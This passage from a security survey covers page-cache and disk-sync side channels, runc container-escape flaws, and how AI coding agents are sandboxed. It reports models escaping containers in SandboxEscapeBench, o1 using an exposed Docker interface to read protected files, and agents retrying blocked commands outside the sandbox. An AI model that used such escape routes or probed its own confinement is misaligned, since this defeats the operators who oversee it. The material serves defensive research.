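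Neela and colleagues found further ways around the fix. Version 6.5 of the Linux kernel had introduced `cachestat`, a system call that reports how much of a file is in memory, even to programs that could no longer get this information from `mincore`. The team used it to build a covert channel that carried 37.7 kilobytes per second, over five times the Linux rate from 2019. They could also tell which of the 100 most popular websites someone was opening in Firefox, with an F1 score of 90.5%. (An F1 score combines the share of guesses that are right with the share of cases found, with 100% being perfect.) Kernel developers restricted `cachestat` in February 2025.

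Docker blocks `cachestat` by default, but timing still leaked information between containers. In a small test, one container detected all five times another started a command shell.

Neela and colleagues suggest restricting which programs can ask the kernel to drop a file from the cache, since on most personal computers not every program needs to do this. The restriction would stop three of their five techniques. The other two fill memory until the kernel drops the file on its own, which is much harder to forbid. The paper describes the problem as open.

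Stronger isolation does not automatically help either. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used only timing to look for the leak across the boundaries of Docker containers, full virtual machines and two systems in between. One was gVisor, Google's sandbox, which handles most of a container's system calls in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program. The other was Kata Containers, which runs each container in a small virtual machine.

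Whether one sandbox could detect what another had recently read depended mainly on how each reached its storage. It could if their reads ended up at a file that the host cached, even when both sandboxes were virtual machines. The signal disappeared if the host bypassed its cache or gave the sandboxes a dedicated disk. In one Kata set-up, a page that had not been read recently took 2.6 to 2.8 times as long to load as one that another sandbox had just read. With the host's cache bypassed, the ratio was 0.97, which is no useful difference. An operator can close this leak by changing a storage setting, but loses the speed that the shared cache provides.

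### Requests to save data to disk

When a program writes a file, the kernel normally keeps the data in memory and copies it to disk later. Databases and mail servers cannot risk losing data in a power cut, so they call `fsync`, which waits until a file is safely on disk. *Sync+Sync* (Jiang and Wang, 2023) found that an `fsync` call took about 43 microseconds instead of 21 when another program was making one at the same time. The programs used unrelated files, but both had to wait for the disk and the file system's journal (its running record of changes).

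A private file tree does not prevent this, because the two programs don't need to share a file. The channel carried 20,000 bits per second between two programs on the same file system, with an error rate of about 0.40%, and about 1,200 bits per second between two virtual machines.

An attacker can use `fsync` to spy only on victims that call it often. Jiang and Wang correctly classified 115 of 120 database operations from their effect on the delay, but they could reliably recognise only two of the 20 websites they tested. Those two stored data in the browser's built-in database, while the others rarely triggered `fsync`.

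In *I know What You Sync*, Gu, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2024) got far more information from a related call, `syncfs`. The call writes out everything waiting to go to a file system, including other programs' data, so the time it takes reflects how much those programs have written. The victim only has to write files, as a browser does whenever it saves parts of a page. On a computer running Chrome, they identified which of 100 websites someone was loading, with an average F1 score of 93.8%.

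They also built covert channels on four file systems. The slowest used ext4, the default on most Linux systems, and reached 0.94 kilobits per second. The fastest used the Windows file system, NTFS, from Linux and reached 7.61 kilobits per second with an error rate of 1.9%. Between two containers on NTFS, the rate fell to 0.23 kilobits per second because each call took hundreds of times longer.

One defence is to limit how often a program may call `syncfs`. Gu and colleagues tested this on an Android phone, where they had identified which of 15 apps a user was opening.

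| Calls per second | F1 score for identifying the app |
| --- | --- |
| 150,000 | 93.5% |
| 15,000 | 33.0% |
| 15 | 8.1% |

Random guessing would score about 6.7%, so the strictest limit nearly removes the leak. But programs use the call to protect data against crashes, and the researchers warn that limiting it could cause data loss or damage the file system. They also propose a narrower call that writes out only the caller's own data, which would address the cause of the leak.

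The `fsync` delay is harder to remove because it comes from programs waiting for the same disk. Jiang and Wang suggest giving each customer a separate storage device, which costs more and wastes space, or keeping files on network storage, which is slower. A background program could also make extra `fsync` calls at random to hide the real ones, but this would slow down everyone using the disk.

### Processor caches

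Processors have small, fast caches that hold recently used memory in 64-byte lines and leak much finer detail than the page cache. In Prime+Probe, an observer detects that a victim's activity has pushed the observer's own data out of the cache. In Flush+Reload, the observer detects that the victim has used memory that both can read. Flush+Reload is more precise, and Gruss and colleagues point out that the shared memory it needs nearly always comes from the page cache, so permission to read a system library is usually enough to obtain it. A sandbox that checks system calls cannot block these observations, because a program makes no system call when it reads memory it already has. Cryptographers protect their software with constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on secret data, but Neela and colleagues consider this unrealistic for general-purpose programs.

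### How analysts find channels

Researchers found most of these leaks one at a time. Kemmerer wanted a method that would find them systematically, preferably while a system was still on paper. The analyst draws up a table, the shared resource matrix, with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation. An R means that the operation refers to the attribute, and an M means that it modifies it. Part of the matrix for Kemmerer's example, a simple file system, looks like this:

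| Attribute of a file | Write | Read | Lock | Unlock | Open for reading | Ask whether locked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | M | R | | | | |
| Whether it is locked | R | | R, M | R, M | R | R |
| Which processes are reading it | | R | R | | R, M | |

A row can contain a channel only if one process can modify the attribute and another can detect the change. File contents pass this test, but they are an overt channel, which the ordinary access rules already cover. The lock also passes, but people don't normally think of a lock as a place to keep data, so the analyst has to examine it more closely.

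Some references are indirect. Suppose the login operation checks the password file and then updates a list of active users. An operation that reads the list may reveal something about the passwords, even though it never opens the password file. The analyst adds an R for each indirect reference until none are left to add. Someone must then work out whether two processes could communicate through each remaining row, which Kemmerer says takes "imagination and insight".

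The matrix is only as complete as the description it is based on. Kemmerer recommended starting from an English description and repeating the analysis on the formal specification and the finished code, because the earlier versions cannot reveal every channel. He also assumed a computer with a single processor, which runs one process at a time.

*Detecting Covert Channels*, a university lecture on the method, says that the matrix works for storage channels but not for timing channels. Kemmerer gave criteria for both kinds, but a list of what each operation reads and changes would not normally include the fact that a read takes fifty times as long when the page is on disk. An analyst could fill in the whole matrix for Linux, see that only privileged programs can query the page cache, and wrongly conclude that the cache was safe.

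Modern systems are also far larger than Kemmerer's example. To find which Linux system calls could reveal the state of the page cache, Neela and colleagues examined every call that accepts a file or a path. They worked mostly by hand, because there were too many file systems, settings and hardware variants for automatic tools to handle. Even a complete list would have gone out of date when the next kernel version added a relevant call, as happened with `cachestat`.

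A designer can instead avoid the kind of sharing that creates channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a 1992 paper, identifies the main problem as dynamic allocation, in which the system assigns resources according to current demand. It recommends fixed, delayed or manual allocation instead. The page cache is allocated dynamically, since it holds the files that programs have recently used. Giving each sandbox a separate, fixed cache would stop one sandbox from affecting which files another has cached, but some of that memory would often go unused.

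### How much a channel can carry

Kemmerer expected some channels to be unavoidable in a working system, so he advised measuring each one before deciding whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. Two years later, the US Department of Defense (1985) published rough thresholds in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for computers that hold classified information. The department considered a covert channel's bandwidth high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered less than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommended that systems be able to log the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

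A raw rate overstates what a noisy channel can deliver, because the sender has to spend some of it on correcting errors. If a channel sends *R* bits per second and each bit has a probability *p* of arriving wrong, its capacity is

*C* = *R*(1 − *H*(*p*))

where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H* measures how much uncertainty the errors create. It is 0 when every bit arrives correctly and 1 when half of them are wrong, because the received bits are then no better than random guesses. The formula assumes that 0s and 1s are equally likely to flip and that errors are independent.

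For the `syncfs` channel on NTFS, *R* is 7.61 kilobits per second and *p* is 0.019. *H* is then about 0.136, so the capacity is 7.61 × 0.864, or about 6.6 kilobits per second. At that rate, a page of 2,000 8-bit characters (16,000 bits) would take about 2.4 seconds to send, compared with 4.4 hours at 1 bit per second. The capacity is approximate because Gu and colleagues' error rate also counts lost and inserted bits, which the formula does not allow for.

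The next table applies the same calculation to other published channels.

| Channel | Sender and receiver | Bits per second | Error rate | Time for 16,000 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Page cache, Neela and colleagues | Two programs | 302,000 | Under 0.0003% | 0.05 seconds |
| Page cache, Gruss and colleagues | Two sandboxes on Linux | 56,000 | Under 0.00003% | 0.3 seconds |
| `fsync`, Jiang and Wang | Two programs | 20,000 | 0.40% | 0.8 seconds |
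| Page cache by timing, Abudraham and colleagues | Two Docker containers | 478 | None observed | 33 seconds |
| Page cache by timing, Abudraham and colleagues | Two gVisor sandboxes | 291 | 2.0% | 64 seconds |
| `syncfs`, Gu and colleagues | Two containers | 230 | 2.4% | 83 seconds |
| Page cache, Gruss and colleagues | A web server and a remote computer | 7.74 | 0.2% | 35 minutes |

By the 1985 standard, every channel in the table except the last would count as high-bandwidth. The rates come from different computers, so small differences between them mean little.

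### Whether slow and noisy channels matter

There are good reasons to think these channels seldom matter in practice. Researchers measured most of the rates on quiet machines, using a sender and receiver they had written and installed themselves. Rates also fall sharply across stronger boundaries. The `syncfs` channel, for example, was 33 times slower between containers than between ordinary programs. That is too slow for stealing a lot of data, since a gigabyte would take about 16 months at the channel's capacity between containers.

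A strong encryption key is only 256 bits long, so the same channel could carry it in less than two seconds. Even at 1 bit per second, the top of the range that the Department of Defense considered acceptable, sending the key would take just over four minutes. Anyone who had already copied the encrypted data another way could then read all of it. The 1985 thresholds compare a channel's speed with a terminal's, but the size of the secret and how long the program runs are more relevant. A program that runs for a day at 1 bit per second can send more than five pages of text.

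Noise also protects less than it seems to. Jiang and Wang's channel failed at full speed when a busy mail server was using the disk. About 67% of the bits arrived wrong, and the researchers counted the channel's capacity as zero. When they slowed it to one bit every 1.2 milliseconds, the error rate fell to about 38%. Even at that error rate, the capacity formula gives about 37 bits per second, enough to send a key in seven seconds. Real errors would probably come in bursts as the mail server's load changed, so the true figure may well be lower.

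Other programs' activity can even make a signal clearer. Abudraham and colleagues ran up to 60 programs that constantly read files, thinking this might hide the difference between cached and uncached pages. The difference grew instead, because reading an uncached page became much slower while reading a page that a neighbour had just read stayed fast.

Noise disrupts side channels more than covert channels, because the spy cannot make the victim repeat its activity or slow it down. Gu and colleagues could identify which of 20 YouTube videos someone was watching, with an F1 score of 95.7%. The score fell to 79.6% with one browser tab open in the background and to 74.9% with five, still far above the 5% that guessing would have scored.

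A low error rate between cooperating programs is also weak evidence of how well a spy would do. Abudraham and colleagues tested gVisor in two modes. Their covert channel had an error rate of 0.06% in the mode that uses the processor's virtualization hardware and 2.0% in the other. They then tried to detect which of six actions someone was performing on a WordPress website, from the parts of the database program that were in memory. They were right 97.7% of the time in the mode with the noisier covert channel, but only 49.7% in the hardware mode, where they recognised every newly published post but never the addition of a new user. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Identifying one of six equally likely actions takes only about 2.6 bits, so a channel's capacity is a poor guide to what such a spy could learn.

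## Container escapes: when a grant allows action as well as observation

A container escape lets a confined program act on its host, for example by changing the host's files or running programs outside the container. A leak only gives the program information, such as disk-read timings that may reveal what its neighbours are doing. *Lic-Sec* (2020), a paper on security profiles for Docker, does not count becoming root, the administrator account, inside the container as an escape unless the attack also breaks the isolation between the container and the host. Root in a Docker container normally has only 14 of the 38 capabilities, the units into which Linux divides root's powers.

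### Grants that carry authority

Some things a program receives for convenience, such as a handle to an open file, let it act as well as observe. A program that inherits a handle from the process that started it can use a file that its own policy would not let it open, just as a program can keep using files it opened before its sandbox took effect.

A control socket is riskier. Docker's background service receives commands through a socket, and an operator may expose that socket to a container so that a monitoring program can list the other containers. The same socket also accepts commands to start a new container with access to all the host's files. A policy can let a program read a file without letting it write, but a program has to send the service a message even to request information, so permission to use the socket normally covers both requests for information and commands that change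 things.

Containers can also reach a control socket by accident. *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, by Reeves, Tian and colleagues, describes a flaw in containerd, which manages containers for Docker. Any container that shared the host's network could reach containerd's control socket and use it to start an unrestricted container. The developers fixed this by moving the socket to an ordinary path in the file system, where file permissions apply.

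Procfs can also allow action as well as observation, because some status files accept writes. A program that can write to a file under `/proc/sys` may be able to change a kernel setting for the whole host. Even read access can let a program act on the host if a file contains a password for an account there.

### The runc flaws of 2019, 2024 and 2025

The best-documented escapes involve runc, the program that Docker, Kubernetes and many other tools use to start containers. It runs on the host, usually with high privileges, and prepares each container before handing over to the container's own program. Several serious flaws were in this handover.

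Procfs gives every process a reference to the program file it is running, which helps a program find or restart itself. When runc entered a container, this reference led to the host's copy of runc. A hostile container could overwrite that copy and so run code as root on the host. Aleksa Sarai, one of runc's maintainers, announced the flaw in *CVE-2019-5736* (2019).

The flaw affected every version of runc, and therefore Docker before version 18.09.2, according to Canonical's *CVE-2019-5736* (2019). The container systems LXC and Apache Mesos had similar flaws. An attacker could exploit the flaw only if someone started a container from the attacker's image or ran a command in a container the attacker had already altered. The fix makes runc clone its program file before entering a container, so the reference no longer leads to the original. No policy author had knowingly granted access to runc,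 so reviewing the container's list of permissions would not have revealed the problem.

The next major flaw, in 2024, was a file handle that runc left open. According to Sarai (2024), runc closed its internal handles before running the container's code, but one was still open when it set the working directory, the folder in which a program starts. A container's configuration can choose this folder, so the open handle allowed a new process to start in a folder on the host and gain access to the host's files.

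OSV's *runc vulnerable to container breakout through process.cwd trickery and leaked fds* (2024) lists runc 1.1.11 and earlier as affected by the flaw. Version 1.1.12 closes all unneeded handles earlier and checks that the working directory is inside the container. Besides updating, users could only use trusted images and avoid running extra commands in existing containers. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that Sarai considered several other runtimes potentially vulnerable to similar attacks, or insufficiently protected against them.

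In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three related flaws. Each could let an attacker change procfs files that control the host, which might crash it or allow a full escape.

The first concerned masked paths, the defence that hides leaky status files from containers. To mask a file, runc covers it with the container's null device, `/dev/null`. But runc did not properly check that this was the real null device, so an attacker could gain write access to a procfs file instead. The flaw affected all known versions of runc.

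While fixing this, the developers found a variant that only leaked information. If the null device was missing, runc skipped the mask and reported no error. The developers had designed it to ignore such errors so that one configuration could list files that do not exist on every machine. The variant exposed masked files but did not allow the same escape, according to GitLab's advisory database, because runc makes the most dangerous files read-only instead of masking them. If an exposed file had been writable, the same flaw could have allowed an escape.

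The second flaw was a similar missing check on the console, the terminal device that lets people type commands into a container. It affected versions from 1.0.0-rc3 onwards.

The third involved the writes runc makes to procfs to apply security labels and kernel settings while preparing a container. An attacker could redirect these writes so that the container started without its label or runc changed a host setting for the attacker. This too affected all known versions. The maintainers had discussed the possibility at conferences and were working on a thorough fix when they received the report. Their fix for an earlier version of the problem had checked only that runc was writing to a procfs file, not that it was the right file.

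All three flaws required control over how a container's files are mounted, which an attacker can get through an untrusted image or build file. A program already running in an ordinary container generally could not exploit the flaws unless it could also influence how containers start. The usual extra protections varied in how well they worked, as the table shows. A user namespace makes root in the container an ordinary user on the host.

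| Flaw | User namespace | Default AppArmor profile | SELinux |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masked paths | Blocks the writes | Blocks the attack | Does not help |
| Console | Blocks the writes | Does not help | Should block the attack |
| Redirected writes | Blocks most of them if runc also runs without root privileges | Does not stop the full attack | Does not stop the full attack |

The third flaw could also switch off AppArmor and SELinux, so an attacker who combined it with either of the others could get past both protections.

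The fix took more than 20 patches, and the maintainers also checked every write that runc makes. The first version rejected images containing links to missing files, which runc had previously tolerated. Such images are rare, and the one example Sarai had received had a broken link at `/etc/resolv.conf`. After more than one distributor complained, Sarai restored support for these images.

### How often grants are the cause

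Reeves and colleagues sort escapes by whether they exploit a misconfigured container, a bug in the Linux kernel or a bug in the container runtime. An incidental grant can contribute to any of these, but none of the published counts lists escapes involving such grants separately.

The most detailed count covers runtimes only. Reeves and colleagues collected 59 vulnerabilities in 11 runtimes, published between January 2016 and March 2021. They found public exploit code for 28, of which 13 allowed an escape. Nine exploits covered those 13 vulnerabilities, and all nine relied on part of the host that the runtime had exposed inside the container:

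- Three used a mishandled file handle.
- Three used a component that lacked proper access control.
- Three used a program from the host that ran under the container's influence.

This is good evidence that convenience features cause many runtime escapes, but the runtime usually exposed these parts by mistake, not because a policy allowed it. The sample leaves out misconfiguration, kernel bugs and flaws without public exploit code, so it cannot show what share of all escapes runtimes cause. User namespaces stopped seven of the nine exploits, but a survey the paper cites found that 58% of containers still ran as root.

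Path lookup is another recurring source of flaws. *Bulkhead* (2026) lists at least 20 since 2017 in which container software followed a path to the wrong place, either because it resolved the path incorrectly or because the path changed between the check and its use. The list includes flaws in Docker, Kubernetes, runc, NVIDIA's container tools and Auto-GPT, an early AI agent.

The main evidence on kernel bugs comes from *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security*, in which Lin, Lei and colleagues tested 88 public exploits against Docker's default settings in 2018. Fifty of them (57%) worked, but 44 of those attacked ordinary software, such as a web application inside the container. The researchers ran those 44 attacks from outside the container, so they do not count as escapes. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, nevertheless describes all 50 as able to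 breach containers.

The exploits most relevant to escapes were the 37 designed to gain root's full powers. Only four worked under the default settings. Seven more worked when Lin and colleagues added one capability, which lets a program configure network addresses, routes and firewalls. They considered this capability likely to be allowed in practice because some programs need it. Granting it nearly tripled the number of successful exploits, even though the underlying flaws were in the kernel. A count that assigned each escape a single cause would therefore leave out either the grant or the kernel flaw.

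Misconfiguration is probably common, but the studies do not measure how many escapes it causes. In *A Comprehensive Analysis and Evaluation of Docker Container Attack and Defense Mechanisms*, Haq, Nguyen and colleagues list it as a possible cause in eight of nine types of attack, and bugs in container engines in five. *Understanding the Security Risks of Docker Hub*, a study of 2.2 million container images, found commands for starting images that could expose the host's files or display. A user who copies and runs such a command grants the container that access without any software bug.

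### How AI models perform on escape tests

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container-escape tasks. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues planted a known weakness in each task (*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, 2026). Four tasks involved the software that manages groups of containers, eight the runtime or its settings, and six the kernel. Each container ran inside a virtual machine, so a model that escaped was still isolated from the real host.

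The models could run commands in the container, usually as root. They were told to escape but not which weakness was present. Nobody monitored them or tried to stop them. Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per attempt. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Attempts that escaped |
| --- | --- |
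| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

The results depended heavily on difficulty. The large models usually succeeded at tasks that would take a security professional under half an hour, such as escaping from a container with an exposed Docker control socket. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 escaped in 40% of attempts at the middle difficulty level, and no model succeeded at the two hardest levels. Willingness to keep trying also affected the scores. GPT-5.2 stopped before reaching its token limit in 92% of its failed attempts.

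Within two months of the first results, newer models had done much better. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped on every task at least once in five attempts. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had crashed during the attack. The newer models had a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original, so the improvement reflects both better models and longer attempts.

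The benchmark measures whether a model can find and use a weakness known to be present. It does not estimate how often a model would escape from a fully updated, well-configured and monitored container. During development, models also found four escape routes that the researchers had left open by mistake, including default login details for the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues cite an earlier test in which OpenAI's o1 model found a Docker control interface that the testers had mistakenly left exposed on the host, and used it to read protected files.

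### Whether leaks come before escapes

An attacker who knows more about a host should find it easier to escape a container, and the evidence for this is strongest for kernel exploits. Linux loads its kernel at a random memory address each time it starts, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the code to target. Lin and colleagues found that all 11 exploits that gained full root powers first had to get past this protection, usually by finding out where the kernel was.

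In 2018 a container could often get the address of the kernel's code from the kernel's log, which ordinary programs read to diagnose problems. The leak was temporary, because the log has a fixed length and new messages eventually replace old ones. It also gave an attacker only the address. Each exploit needed that address, but it also needed a separate kernel bug to change anything.

The kernel's version number is less direct help for an escape, since a program can use it to work out which published flaws might work. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running AI-written code. Daytona, which uses runc, reported the host's exact kernel version, while gVisor reported a made-up one. Hiding the version makes it harder to choose an attack, but it does not remove the flaws, and a program can still try several attacks.

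The runc flaws do not fit the claim. According to Sarai's advisories, an attacker needs control over an image, a build file or a container's settings, but no secret about the host. Many misconfigurations can also be exploited without such secrets. For example, a program with access to Docker's control socket may have to search for it, but can use it without knowing the host's name, time zone or memory figures.

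Marchand and colleagues tested the value of information more directly by telling two models which weakness each task contained. When limited to fewer than 100,000 tokens, both models escaped much faster with the hint. At larger limits, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5, which may have learned enough by exploring. A hint that names the weakness is far more useful than most leaks. Since many attempts cost only about a dollar, a capable model can often make up for missing information by searching longer, unless the operator notices and stops it.

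## Sandboxes for AI coding agents and what changes when the program is an agent

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on software by running tools in a loop. It reads files, edits them, runs tests and uses the results to decide what to do next. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor can do this on a developer's computer, which may also hold private keys, browser history and unrelated projects. All three have sandboxes that limit what a command can change or contact, but by default let it read most of the disk.

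### What a command can read by default

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and is off until a user turns it on. A sandboxed command can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, in May 2026 a sandboxed command could read the entire computer except certain denied directories. Anthropic described the same default in October and added a warning that it lets commands read credential files. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to list their own.

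In June, Anthropic explained that broad read access is useful for reaching system libraries and dependencies. That need is incidental, but libraries take up only a small part of the disk, so the grant is too broad in the same way as a rule that allows everything under `/usr`. Users can now turn on a setting that blocks the home directory and other places where people keep files but leaves the working directories readable.

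Codex sandboxes commands from the start and, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, keeps network access off by default. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*, a June 2026 article that draws on an OpenAI engineer's account, reports that Codex can read files on the user's computer but write only in the current project. OpenAI's newer permission profiles, still in beta in July, appear to keep this default. One example in OpenAI's *Permissions* extends the built-in profile for project work with a rule that denies reads across the whole disk, which would be redundant if the built-in profile already denied them.

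The same example then restores read access to `:minimal`, OpenAI's name for the platform and runtime paths that common tools need. According to a comment in the example, an agent has to read folders such as `/usr/bin` to get work done. In effect, `:minimal` is a set of incidental permissions that OpenAI chooses rather than the user.

According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, which announced the sandbox in version 2.0 for macOS, a command can read the file system, except for files the user has listed in `.cursorignore`. It can write to the project and `/tmp`, but has no network access. However, a July 2026 reply in the Cursor forum thread *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository* confirmed that the sandbox applies the list to commands only in projects that use Git version control. In other folders, Cursor's own file tools still apply the list, but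 commands may be able to read the listed files.

Plaskett (2026), in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, compared Claude Code, Codex and Cursor for the security company NCC Group. All three use Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, a tool that uses namespaces to give a program a private view of the system. Cursor's editor turns its macOS sandbox on by default, while Claude Code relies on asking the user for permission. Anthropic's desktop app includes Cowork, a background agent that runs in a virtual machine, but the app's coding tab appears to share its code with the command-line version of Claude Code. Plaskett found it hard to tell which behaviour the vendors intended and which they would treat as a vulnerability.

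Plaskett writes that Cursor asks for approval before accessing content outside the project, but according to Cursor's announcement, commands can read the whole file system. Plaskett may have meant only writes, or Cursor may have tightened its default after version 2.0.

The products also handle sandbox failures differently. Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox if a component of the sandbox is missing. Codex refuses to run a command if the macOS sandbox cannot enforce the chosen policy.

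### Agent Safehouse's closed home directory

Agent Safehouse, the tool that writes macOS policies for coding agents, starts by denying everything. According to its *Default Assumptions (Allow vs Disable)*, a command can use the project directory, system and runtime paths, and programs the user has installed. It cannot read a file in the home directory unless a narrower rule allows it. Thirty optional features add access to resources such as the clipboard, cloud credentials and Docker. One of them, `wide-read`, lets a command read the whole disk, and the project labels it a "high-risk convenience mode".

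Even this policy has incidental grants that reveal information about the user. It lets a command list the top level of `~/.config` and `~/.cache`, because tools look there for their own folders. Each folder usually has its application's name, so the listing shows much of what the user has installed. The policy blocks the private SSH keys but lets a command read the SSH configuration and the list of known servers, which Git needs for some remote repositories. These files can contain the names of a company's internal servers and the user's login name on each.

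Agent Safehouse leaves the network open so that agents can reach package registries and other services. Its *Overview & Philosophy* acknowledges that the sandbox does not fully prevent a program from sending out data from files it is allowed to read. The project puts productivity ahead of "paranoid lockdown" and aims to reduce damage rather than isolate agents perfectly. The table shows that its defaults are nearly the reverse of Claude Code's.

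| Product | Sandbox on by default | What a sandboxed command can read | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, October 2026 | No | The whole computer, except certain denied directories | Closed, with approval for each new domain |
| Codex, mid-2026 | Yes | Files across the user's computer | Off |
| Cursor, version 2.0 | Yes, on macOS | The file system, except ignored files | Off |
| Agent Safehouse, October 2026 | Yes, for any agent started through it | The project, system and tool paths, and a few items in the home directory | Open |

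NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, in a sandbox that lets it write only to `/sandbox`, `/tmp` and `/dev/null`. The agent can still read `/usr`, `/lib`, `/proc`, `/etc` and `/var/log`, according to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026). Those directories hold most of the runtime and status files that ordinary programs need. The account and time zone files may reveal nothing about the host if they belong to the container, but parts of `/proc` can still describe the whole machine.

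### The agent works outside its own sandbox

Even a perfectly confined program, in Lampson's sense, may pass information to its caller. The caller of a sandboxed command is the agent, which receives everything the command prints. In Claude Code, the agent's tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox, as do local MCP servers, which supply extra tools. The domain list that limits commands does not limit the web tool, and denying sandboxed commands access to a path does not stop the file-reading tool from reading it.

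Separate permission rules cover those tools, but these rules also have gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation for November 2026, a rule against reading a file does not stop a Python script from opening it. Protecting a file therefore requires both kinds of rule. Anthropic suggests that users who want a single boundary instead run the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

The permission system also treats most metadata as harmless. Claude Code classifies `ls`, `find` and `stat` as read-only and normally runs them without asking. It does the same for `ps`, which lists running processes, unless the command might print their environment variables. On Linux, the sandbox normally gives commands a fresh `/proc` that hides other processes. It cannot do this in an ordinary container, where users may have to turn on a weaker mode that exposes process information.

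A command's output can leave the computer even when the command has no network access, because data from a local Claude Code session travels through Anthropic's servers, where the model runs. If a command prints the host name, the model receives it. Lampson would call this a legitimate channel, like the bill for a service, and the agent could not work without it.

### Least privilege when nobody knows the next task

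Applying least privilege requires knowing what the program is supposed to do. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents differ from ordinary software in this respect. A phone app has a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can check the list against the code. An agent has no fixed program to check, because it "synthesizes many programs on the fly". Its policy has to suit all the programs the model might write or run.

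In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write.

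A policy that covers many tasks in advance will be too broad for each of them. Suppose an agent handles ten kinds of task, each of which needs the same 20 runtime grants and five of its own. The full policy has 20 + (10 × 5) = 70 grants, but a single task uses only 25, so about 64% of the policy is unnecessary for that task. With 50 kinds of task, the share rises to about 91%. Yet none of the grants was added carelessly, since each passes the removal test for some task.

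The alternative is to ask the user each time. Plaskett notes that people who see too many prompts may approve them without reading, which is one reason vendors added sandboxes. Cursor's developers had also found that simple lists of approved commands gave agents more access than intended, even when the command was `find`, which searches for files.

Narrow policies fail in ways that the people who write them are unlikely to foresee. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, concerns the default Mac shell, which starts before any command the agent runs. The shell reads several hardware parameters that were missing from Cursor's list of permitted reads, so every command failed without an error message. In *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, a user reports that the compiler for the Mojo language crashed because it could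 not read the sizes of two processor caches. Codex had no setting for granting such a narrow permission, so the user modified a copy of Codex to add it. Otherwise, every use of the compiler required approval.

Most users will not modify the sandbox, and the easier workarounds give the program much more access than it needs. Claude Code lets users exempt a tool from the sandbox, and the tool then runs with the user's full access. Anthropic suggests this for Docker and for some tools written in Go that fail on macOS. An incidental permission, such as reading a harmless fact about the processor, may reveal a little about the host, but refusing it can lead users to run the program outside the sandbox.

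Christodorescu and colleagues propose research on predicting a policy from each request. But an agent's context, the text it is working from, may already include web pages or files from strangers, which could influence the prediction. Clearing the context before each task would be safer, but the agent would lose track of its earlier work. Two systems they discuss, CaMeL and FIDES, have the agent write a program for the whole task first, so that existing security tools can analyse it before it runs. This approach assumes that each tool the agent uses has a clear meaning, which doesn't fit well with a shell that can run any other program.

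In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the language model to an untrusted user, the software that runs the agent to the kernel, and the tools to system calls. They exclude coding agents, whose environments they consider more tightly controlled, but the comparison suits those agents too. An operating system cannot predict what its users will do either, so it gives each one an account with fixed limits and lets them run what they like within it. But ordinary accounts protect users' files from one another and do little to hide information about the machine itself, which is why Zhang and Wang could read another user's process status on a standard Linux system. A sandbox that treats the agent as a user will tend to expose the same information.

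### What an adversarial agent adds to the threat

An agent may act against its operator because an attacker has hidden instructions in something it reads (prompt injection) or because the model itself pursues a harmful aim. In both cases the agent is more flexible than ordinary malware, whose author has to decide in advance what it will look for and how it will respond.

A fixed program can recognise a company's search domain only if its programmer included that domain. A language model has general knowledge about companies, places and software, so it may understand facts that nobody told it to look for. For example, it could work out whose computer it is using from a login name, a folder named after a client and a list of internal servers. This is an inference from language models' general abilities. The experiments on browser fingerprints and container leaks used single-purpose programs,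 so they did not measure how much more a model would learn from the same data.

The evidence that agents adapt is better, because they do so in normal use. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a connection, the agent receives the name of the blocked host. It then analyses the failure and may try to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, Claude Code refuses the retry, asks the user, leaves the decision to a second model or allows it automatically. An adversarial agent would be just as persistent and would learn more about the policy from each refusal. The models in Marchand and colleagues' escape tests likewise found routes that nobody had planned.

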